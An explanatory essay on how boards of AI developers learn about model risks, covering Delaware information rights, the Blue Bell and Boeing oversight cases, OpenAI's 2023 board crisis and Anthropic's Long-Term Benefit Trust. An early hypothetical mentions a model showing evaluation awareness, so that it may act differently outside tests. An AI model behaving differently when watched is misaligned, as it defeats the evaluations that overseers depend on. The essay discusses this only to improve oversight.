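# What the boards of AI developers are told: information rights, safety committees and technical advisers

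## How directors learn what a company's systems can do

A board of directors legally oversees a company. It appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can replace the executives who run the business day to day. In a company that develops artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent Alphabet, the board is the last check inside the company on what it builds and releases. Directors can only check what they know about, and an AI model's abilities are hard to know. Engineers train a model on large amounts of data rather than writing its abilities into it line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it has learned, including whether it can do dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks. Directors do not run these tests, and few of them would know how.

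Most directors also do the job part-time. They have careers elsewhere, meet a handful of times a year, and prepare by reading papers written by executives or their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the *General Corporation Law* says a company's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a large company, managers nearly always run the business under the board's direction, while directors choose the managers, set limits and ask questions. The managers whose work the board has to judge therefore also describe that work to the board, and a chief executive who badly wants a launch can influence how much space its risks get in the board's papers.

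### From a test result to a board paper

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a developer wants to know whether its new model can attack computer systems. An evaluation team gives the model 100 practice break-ins, and it succeeds at 31. This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The most useful part of the team's forty-page report is the caveats. In nine of the failures, the model was on the right track when it ran out of time. Two engineers spent a week on elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability with better instructions and tools, and they suspect that another month would have raised the score well above 40. In a few transcripts, the model writes that the exercise looks like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and because of it the team can't be sure the model would behave the same way outside a test.

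The head of safety condenses the forty-page report into two pages for the executives. Those pages give the cyberattack score as 31%, below the company's limit of 50%, with the caveat that it is probably an underestimate. The executives' launch summary includes the score and the limit but not the caveat. The board paper covers a dozen subjects and has one row on cyberattacks, marked with a green square.

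Nobody in this chain lied. Each writer shortened a document for a busier reader and cut whatever seemed least necessary. But the evaluators' doubt about their number was lost, and a director looking at the green square cannot tell that they had any. Filtered information is information that management selects, summarises or delays before directors see it, and directors cannot easily tell whether the filtering was deliberate. Honest reporting also cannot correct an error in the evaluation itself. If the model's true success rate is 55%, the full forty pages would mislead even a director who read all of them.

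The director ends up with what safety engineers call a process model, the picture of a system on which its overseer acts. Examples are a pilot's belief about the plane's altitude and a plant operator's belief that a valve is shut. If the pilot's belief is wrong, the pilot can follow every procedure correctly and still fly into a hill. Similarly, a board can faithfully apply a strict rule against releasing any model that scores above 50% on the cyberattack test and still release a dangerous one because its score understated its abilities. A stricter rule does little to help if the score is far too low.

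### What Delaware law gives directors, and asks of them

An information right is an enforceable claim to be told something or to receive it on request. Delaware law gives directors a strong one. Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books "and other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) describes the access of a director with a proper purpose as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of other board members. Judges rarely restrict this access. When one did so in 2016, because the director wanted the records to compete with the company or harm it, the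 law firm Morris James called the decision almost unprecedented.

Stockholders have much narrower rights to information than directors. Since amendments in 2025, a stockholder must make a written demand under oath, describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and ordinarily gets only what is on a fixed list: the charter and bylaws, board minutes, materials the board received in connection with its actions, annual accounts and a few other items. To get anything more, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. A stockholder trying to learn what a company's leaders knew about a danger will therefore mostly find what management had already shown the board.

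A director's right to inspect company records is weaker in practice than on paper. Its wording covers only records, so it does not let a director order a new test or interview the engineer who ran an earlier one. It also helps only a director who knows what to ask for, and a green rating on a summary gives a director no reason to request the forty-page report behind it. Enforcing the right means suing one's own company. Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, the holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove a director with or without cause, so a director who presses hard needs support among the stockholders.

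Section 141(e) covers the opposite situation, in which directors accept the information they are given. It fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, or on an outside expert whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be competent on the subject. Uebler (2010) notes in *The Business Lawyer* that this protection was by then more than six decades old and that boards often have to rely on lawyers, economists and investment bankers. His example is valuing a company, which is subjective and uncertain. Rating a model's dangerous abilities is at least as uncertain. H2O's open-access casebook page, *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, justifies the rule on the grounds that nobody can expect directors to verify every detail, although their reliance has to be reasonable.

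It seems reasonable to let directors rely on other people's reports, since no part-time director could work out alone whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But a director who honestly believed a green safety rating is fairly safe in court even if the rating was wrong. Under section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law, a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of its members, and the other directors may rely on what the committee reports. A safety committee can bring a few directors closer to the evidence, but the others then get that evidence through one more summary.

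Delaware law also requires a board to judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is adequately designed to bring the right information to directors in time, as a matter of ordinary operations. Chancellor William Allen set out this duty in a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, and lawyers now call a suit for breaching it a Caremark claim. Directors can breach it by setting up no reporting system at all, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it.

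Such claims are very hard to win. Allen himself thought this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. First, the stockholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Caremark claims fall under the duty of loyalty, and the State of Delaware explains in its guide to company law that a charter may free directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care but never for breaching their duty of loyalty. Second, bad oversight harms the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to sue. A stockholder can bring the suit instead only by setting out specific facts that cast doubt on whether a majority of the directors could decide impartially, and often has to find those facts in the limited records that section 220 allows.

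### Blue Bell and Boeing

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In early 2015, the bacterium listeria spread from its plants. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, compared what managers had known with what the board's minutes recorded. The court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so the facts below are the stockholder's allegations and the minutes they drew on.

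| Date | What management had | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Laboratory reports on the 20th and 24th of presumptive listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Meeting of the 29th: no mention |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests; three results for coliform bacteria far above the legal limit | Plant operations "discussed briefly"; a good report from the Texas environmental regulator |
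| September 2014 | Part of a year with ten positive listeria tests | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13–21 February 2015 | Positive tests from the Texas health department, then from the company's own swabs | Meeting of the 19th: no mention |
| 23–25 February 2015 | A first, limited recall | First discussion: regulators are looking into the recall, and more information should follow |

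In 2014 the directors received two outside assessments, both favourable. The managers who passed these on also had the listeria results but did not share them with the board. A month after the first recall, as the outbreak spread, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his team.

The lower court had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures, outside auditors and regular reports to the board on operations, so that court thought the stockholder was alleging only that a reporting system had worked badly, which is not a Caremark claim. The Supreme Court disagreed because all of these measures served management. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular place for it on the agenda, and no protocol requiring managers to pass food-safety reports up. Directors did receive reports on operations, but management chose whether to mention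 contamination in them. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the ruling suggests that courts may infer a breach when regular board reports contain nothing on an "intrinsically critical" compliance issue. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to two misdemeanours for shipping contaminated products, and according to the Justice Department it had to pay $17.25 million in criminal penalties.

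Boeing's board was in a similar position with much more at stake. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single sensor forced their noses down. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, allowed the stockholders' oversight claim against the directors to proceed, again on the facts as the stockholders alleged them. No board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety. The company had an internal safety review board, but mid-level managers handled its cases and it had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 plant wrote to the head of the programme that he now hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aeroplane. By the stockholders' account, some warnings of this kind reached senior management but none reached the board. After the first crash the chief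 executive took a week to contact the directors, and his half-page email assured them that the fleet was safe but did not mention the software. About a week later, after a director forwarded him press coverage of a *Wall Street Journal* article about the software, he told the board that the article was "categorically false".

According to Zurn's account, Boeing's internal analyses found that a software failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. They assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and so rated a hazardous event as nearly inconceivable. Directors who had asked for the analysis and read it in full would have been reassured, unless one of them had known enough to question the four-second assumption.

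The suit later settled for $237.5 million, a second note on JD Supra reports, and a commentary on *Boeing* (2021) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance places it in a series of Delaware cases that followed product-safety disasters. These cases are a limited guide for AI developers, because both boards had almost no safety oversight in place. An AI developer with a safety committee and a quarterly paper on its models would easily pass the first Caremark test, even if the paper were poor, because the duty is to make a good-faith effort and courts do not judge how good the result is. Ice cream and airliners are also heavily regulated, and the duty applies most strongly to breaches of law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to see the danger in subprime mortgages, which it treated as business risk. A judge might treat a model's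 dangerous abilities similarly where no statute sets specific duties for the developer, and reporting duties written for AI are recent.

### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so, since October 2025, is the business that OpenAI's nonprofit controls. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The rest of Delaware's company law still applies, so they inspect records, rely on officers and answer for oversight much as other directors do. If they learn that a model is dangerous, they can hold it back at a large cost to investors and defend the decision as the balancing the law requires, though an ordinary board could usually justify the same delay as protecting the company's long-term value. In a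 private company, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing, and the company has to report on its public benefit every two years to stockholders but not to the public.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so no majority owner can remove a director and no investor can sue over poor oversight. Supervision falls mainly to state attorneys general. Section 141 still applies to the governing body, but section 141(j) lets the charter set quite different rules, and many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. Where a nonprofit controls a business, its directors sit on the board of the parent, not of the company that runs the laboratory. Section 220(d), the directors' part of the section, has no clause on the records of subsidiaries, although the stockholders' part does, so what these directors see may depend on how firmly the parent controls the business. OpenAI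 had this structure in November 2023, when its nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in a dispute partly over what he had told the directors. The board took him back within days.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The statutes leave most of the detail to each company, and AI developers have made very different choices. Five questions help to compare them.

1. Who writes the report? At Blue Bell the managers did, and the good news travelled. A paper that comes straight from the evaluation team, or from an outside tester, has passed through fewer hands.
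2. Who can demand more than the report contains? Directors have section 220(d). Trustees, advisers and board observers, who attend meetings without a vote, have whatever a contract or charter gives them.
3. Can directors question staff alone? In the summer of 2018 the worried manager at the 737 plant took his warning to the head of his programme, and by the stockholders' account Boeing's board had no channel of its own for receiving such complaints.
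4. Do the directors have experts of their own? Section 141(e) protects a board that relies on the company's specialists just as fully as one that hires outsiders, so the pressure to hire any has to come from somewhere else.
5. Can they stop anything? Some bodies can halt a release, and others can only recommend that management do so. For those in the second group, a perfectly accurate report may change nothing unless the chief executive agrees with it.

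## What OpenAI's board was and was not told before November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this was "hindering" the board's ability to do its job (Fortune, 2023). Four days later, the directors agreed to take him back. Former directors and executives have since described what they believe he kept from the board or told it inaccurately, some of them under oath in a lawsuit that came to trial in 2026. Altman and the directors who replaced most of that board dispute much of this.

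### A powerful board with no staff

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a business that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of that business. By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had not replaced three other directors who left earlier that year.

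Four of the board's six votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders could not vote the directors out, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the business, had no seat on the board. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the law professor David Schizer testified as an expert in the 2026 trial that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

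The board had no staff of its own to read technical reports or check what managers told it, and its independent members had other jobs. In a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that before he raised his worries about Altman with Toner in 2023, he had not dealt often with her or with McCauley, whom he saw at the office about as often as there were board meetings. Both seemed to him to have "some familiarity" with OpenAI's operations, though he found this hard to assess.

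Half the directors helped run OpenAI, so a claim that "the board" did not know something usually means that the other half, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, did not know it.

### The India test and the Startup Fund

Two of the complaints concern events that the companies themselves have since confirmed, at least in part.

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff and not a board of directors, was supposed to approve new models and important new features before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft denied in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run a small GPT-4 test before the panel reviewed it.

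Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman, has described how the independent directors heard of the test. An employee stopped one of them in a corridor on the way out of a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test in the meeting. The TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India episode among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Directors who relied on the panel to check releases would have wanted to know that OpenAI's main partner had bypassed it. In Altman's defence, Microsoft skipped the review, and the test was small.

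The OpenAI Startup Fund, launched in 2021, invested outside investors' money in young AI companies. Altman legally owned it, although the public took it to be OpenAI's. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had never told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. By Hagey's account, a director first sensed a problem at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, after overhearing a complaint that the fund's profits did not go to OpenAI's investors. The directors then had to ask questions for months to establish who owned it.

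OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary, chosen because it was quick to set up, and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. In the spring of 2024 it filed papers with the US securities regulator that ended his ownership. The filing documents that he owned the fund, but the claim that he concealed this rests on the former directors' word. The complaint concerns conflicts of interest rather than the abilities of any model. It matters here mostly because the directors found out by chance and then had reason to wonder what else they had not been told.

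### ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed the purpose of the charity he had helped to fund. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The witnesses included several people who had taken part in the events of November 2023. They testified under oath and could be prosecuted for lying, but they could still misremember what happened.

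Toner's sworn evidence included the best-known complaint, that she found out about ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*. She said she was not surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this lack of information as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". She had told the same story in her 2024 interview, reported by *Fortune*, saying "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

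Bret Taylor, the software executive who became chairman after the firing, and Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary who joined the board with him, replied in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair answer to the charge that Altman hid a momentous decision, since few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become a mass product, but it does not address the complaint that the independent directors learned of a public release from strangers. Toner's view of Altman's motives is an inference, and an executive who saw no need to tell the board about a minor launch would have behaved the same way.

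The other sworn account concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before it dismissed Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

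Murati established under oath that Altman's version differed from Kwon's. She judged that he knew his version was false, but he may have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer. She did not swear that GPT-4 Turbo was released without a review. Sutskever, whose memo to the directors included the episode, admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether that had happened. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model unreviewed and falsely told others that no review was required. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, but the lawyer still had to prove those facts.

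The alleged falsehood also went to Murati and not to the directors, but it still bears on what they could know. If Murati had believed Altman, she would have had no reason to think that anyone was skipping a required step, and nobody would have had anything to report to the board. An incorrect statement between two executives can misinform a board even if everyone afterwards honestly reports what they believe.

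### What the directors heard about safety reviews

The most specific allegation of a false statement to the board concerns the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

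Hagey's account draws on insiders, and OpenAI has not published the panel's decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Altman was wrong about two of the three features or whether, for instance, he mistook the panel's informal approval for a final decision. Someone inside OpenAI could settle the matter quickly, because the panel either approved a feature or did not. That also makes this the allegation that would damage Altman most if the records confirm it.

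In 2024 Toner made a broader complaint. She said that Altman had on several occasions given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She may have been thinking partly of the GPT-4 approvals. Later that week, at a conference in Geneva, Altman said that he disagreed, respectfully but very significantly, with her recollection of events. McCauley later testified at the trial that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work.

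Toner's deposition raises another problem, separate from Altman's honesty. She said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and Lopatto reports that she described the safety panel's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she was right, even a truthful report that the panel had approved all three enhancements would have given the directors less assurance than it seemed to.

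### Sutskever's memo

By the autumn of 2023, the independent directors had learned about the India test in a corridor, the Startup Fund at a dinner party and ChatGPT on social media. The fullest account they received came from another board member.

Sutskever testified that he discussed his concerns with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the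 board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever said at the trial he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition differs slightly. In it, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until departures earlier in 2023 left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Either way, a serving director had grave doubts about the chief executive for about a year and apparently shared them with the independent directors only near the end, so a board member, as well as managers, filtered what reached the board.

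Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She wrote publicly in March 2024 that she had never gone to the board with complaints about Altman. She said that individual directors had contacted her with questions, and that she had answered by telling them only what Altman had already heard from her.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of the deposition on what Sutskever had not checked. He had not spoken to Kwon for the section on GPT-4 Turbo, which was entirely about Kwon's opinion. He based a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job on Murati's report of a conversation with another executive, without asking that executive. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to others, and that he had "fully believed" what Murati was giving him. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to certain people, including the research leaders Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he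 did not know whether anyone had. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he still thought a second-hand report was a good reason to investigate further.

Two executives who were unhappy with Altman had chosen the memo's contents, and nobody had asked him for his side. The memo may still have been accurate, as it included screenshots and Murati later confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo episode under oath. But the directors had replaced one selective account with another, and they had little means of testing either.

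McCauley's testimony suggests that directors also received conflicting accounts of one another. In October 2023 Toner published a paper containing some implied criticism of OpenAI. According to the TechCrunch report, Altman then misled another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed from the board. Sutskever recalled discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman and said he had supported it at least at one point. Two directors can easily expose a false claim about what one of them thinks by talking to each other, but these directors seldom met.

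### Evidence the directors could not use

The directors' public statement questioned Altman's candour but gave no examples. Employees, investors and Microsoft therefore had no basis for judging the decision, and Altman's allies could offer their own explanation. By Hagey's account, the directors felt they could not explain themselves without exposing Murati as a source. Murati, whom they had made interim chief executive, was soon working to bring Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

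In a deposition played in court, Murati defended her part in this. She said the company had faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the way the directors handled the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. So although Murati supplied most of the evidence against Altman, she did not think it justified what the board did with it. She said her issues with him "were very much around management".

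On 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined. The old board had the legal power to remove Altman, and no owner could overrule it. It reversed its decision because the people the company depended on did not believe the directors, who had little evidence that might have persuaded them.

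### The WilmerHale review

Part of the settlement was an investigation. A committee of two, Taylor and Summers, interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, as Taylor announced in an update that OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December. The firm went through more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and kept the report itself private. By that summary, WilmerHale concluded that:

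- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal;
- the directors' public statement of 17 November accurately gave their decision and their reasons;
- worries about safety or security had not prompted their decision, and neither had the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
- they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns;
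- they had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that Altman's dismissal had been "simply a breakdown in trust". He also said that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, gave him back his seat, and set up a whistleblower hotline and several new committees. It created a safety committee two months later.

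The summary contains no finding on whether Altman was consistently candid, though people often cite it as clearing him. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had accurately stated their reasons for removing him, chiefly that he was not consistently candid. The summary also does not address the GPT-4 approvals, the India test, the Startup Fund or ChatGPT. The phrase "did not mandate removal" means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him, and hardly anyone had claimed they were.

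The finding about safety and the memo's section on the Deployment Safety Board can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". A director can think that GPT-4 is perfectly safe and still object to receiving a wrong account of who had approved it. On that view, the directors were worried about whether they would find out if a product were dangerous, rather than about any particular product.

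The review's independence is harder to judge. Taylor and Summers joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. They chose the investigators, heard their findings and recommended that the full board endorse his return. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too removed from the investigation to assess its integrity. Publishing even part of the report would have settled much more than the summary did, but OpenAI had strong reasons not to reopen the argument.

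### How the trial ended

Altman testified in May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he was an honest person, Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes" after Molo pressed him on the wording. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that he repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues when asked about it. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

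On 18 May a nine-person jury decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft raised money remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

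No court has therefore decided whether Altman misled his directors. The jury did not have to, since Musk's case was about the charity's purpose and his lawyers used the events of 2023 mainly to attack Altman's credibility. The trial did produce sworn testimony, but its value depends partly on the witnesses. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever founded another, Safe Superintelligence, but his evidence also went against his own financial interest in OpenAI. He testified that he still had that interest, that its value had grown since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

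### Misled, or too slow to ask?

People have offered two explanations of what went wrong. One is that Altman misled the board, and the other is that the directors had the means to inform themselves but did not use them properly.

The strongest support for the claim that Altman misled the board is the number of people who describe the same habit. Two independent directors, the chief scientist and the chief technology officer dealt with him in different roles, and all four gave evidence under oath that raised doubts about his candour. Murati called it "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". It is hard to attribute all of this testimony to a single quarrel, but the accounts are not fully independent, since Sutskever took so much from Murati. Most of the six matters are also weaker evidence of deceit than they first appear. ChatGPT, the India test and the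 Startup Fund concern things Altman did not mention. He made the GPT-4 Turbo statement to a colleague, and there is no public list of examples behind Toner's general complaint about safety processes. Only the GPT-4 approvals involve a specific statement to directors about a safety matter that one of them found to be false, and the record that would prove it is not public.

There is therefore a strong case that the independent directors lacked information they needed, and a weaker one that Altman deliberately deceived them about safety. An executive who sees the board as a formality and tells it little can leave it as ignorant as one who lies to it.

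Some of the most damaging evidence against the directors comes from their own side. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". The memo named people who could have confirmed or corrected its claims, but Sutskever knew of nobody who had contacted them. A conversation with Kwon would have shown whether the GPT-4 Turbo episode was a lie or a misunderstanding. The directors also did not give Altman a chance to respond. Doing so would at least have put his explanations on record before the company split over the decision.

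They had reasons to act quickly. Sutskever expected Altman to suppress the inquiry if he heard of it, and half of a six-member board could not openly investigate the chief executive while he and the chairman were also members. Inexperience also does not fully explain why the directors did not know about the India test. Any director could have inspected the records of the safety panel's decisions, but nothing suggested that the test existed until the corridor conversation.

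The criticism is fairer for the period after the winter of 2022. By then Toner had found that what Altman told the board about the GPT-4 approvals did not match the panel's decisions, and a director had learned of the India test by accident. The remedy for both problems was for the directors to receive the panel's decisions directly, along with a list of everything OpenAI and Microsoft were releasing or testing. Comparing the decisions with the list would have exposed the India test and, within a few minutes, answered the question about GPT-4 Turbo that Sutskever still could not answer two years later. Instead, the directors seem to have kept relying on Altman's reports while trusting them less and less, until dismissing him was the only response left.

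## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: the 2023 design and its right to information

In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Anthropic announced an unusual plan for choosing its board. Former OpenAI staff had founded the company, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. It would keep an ordinary company board with investors represented on it, but the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outsiders with no financial stake in the company, would eventually choose most of the directors. Unlike OpenAI's independent directors, who had no shareholder behind them when staff and investors turned against them, Anthropic's trustees are themselves a shareholder, though an unusual one, and they have a right to information that does not depend on sitting on the board.

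### A shareholder with no money at stake

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that directors tend to put stockholders first because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. People outside the company who would suffer if an AI model caused a disaster have none of these powers. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could lawfully weigh the public's interests, but only stockholders could hold them accountable for ignoring those interests.

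Anthropic amended its charter at the close of its Series C, an investment round in 2023, to add Class T shares, which only the Trust holds. The shares carry almost no claim on the company's money, but they let the trustees elect and remove one of the five directors at first, then two, then three. Each step would come after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount. Anthropic promised the trustees a majority within four years in any event, and it gave its newer investors a board seat.

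The legal form is also uncommon. Most trusts hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which Delaware also allows and whose trustees pursue an aim instead. The fullest account of the trustees' rights is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the design. Morley teaches law at Yale, and the other two are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Trust's purpose matches the company's, and trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

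A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must be able to. The Trust Agreement, which governs the trustees, gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The people the trustees are supposed to check can therefore sue the trustees for straying from the Trust's purpose.

Five voting trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones in consultation with the company's directors and chief executive. The first chair was Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other four were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research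 Center. Christiano was the only one who had made his career in technical research on AI safety.

### Notice, requests and directors

The trustees can learn about the company in three ways, each with a different legal basis.

**Advance notice.** The Class T shares entitle the Trust to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The details are in the charter (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation). According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), by AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, the Trust gets five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the charter as Anthropic amended it in September 2026, says the transfer of a sufficiently capable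 model also requires notice. The right to notice doesn't include a veto, so a trustee who objects has only five days to act through the directors whom the Trust elected.

These triggers concern who owns the company and its models. A bad test result is not a board action, and releasing a model to customers does not appear to be a transfer of the model. Notice would therefore warn the trustees of an impending sale of Anthropic, but probably not of the impending release of a dangerous model.

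A separate agreement between the trustees and the company matters more for safety. According to Morley and colleagues, it lets trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". This right is very broad because the Trust's purpose is broad. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) complained that Anthropic's mission leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The same vagueness helps trustees who request documents, since almost anything about a model's risks bears on the long-term benefit of humanity.

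The company may withhold information for certain purposes, and the lawyers give two examples: protecting customers' confidential information, and avoiding "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" that "manifestly exceeds" the benefit to the Trust. The second is hard for the company to meet, since a merely inconvenient request would not qualify. The first could limit what the Trust learns after an incident, because evidence that somebody had used Claude for an attack might be in a customer's records. The agreement may also contain other grounds, since these are only examples.

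Neither the lawyers' account nor Anthropic's announcement names anyone to settle a dispute over a refused request. If the agreement provides no arbitrator, the trustees would have to ask a court to enforce the agreement. A director whose request is refused has a clearer remedy under section 220(d). As a stockholder, the Trust could presumably also use every stockholder's narrower inspection right.

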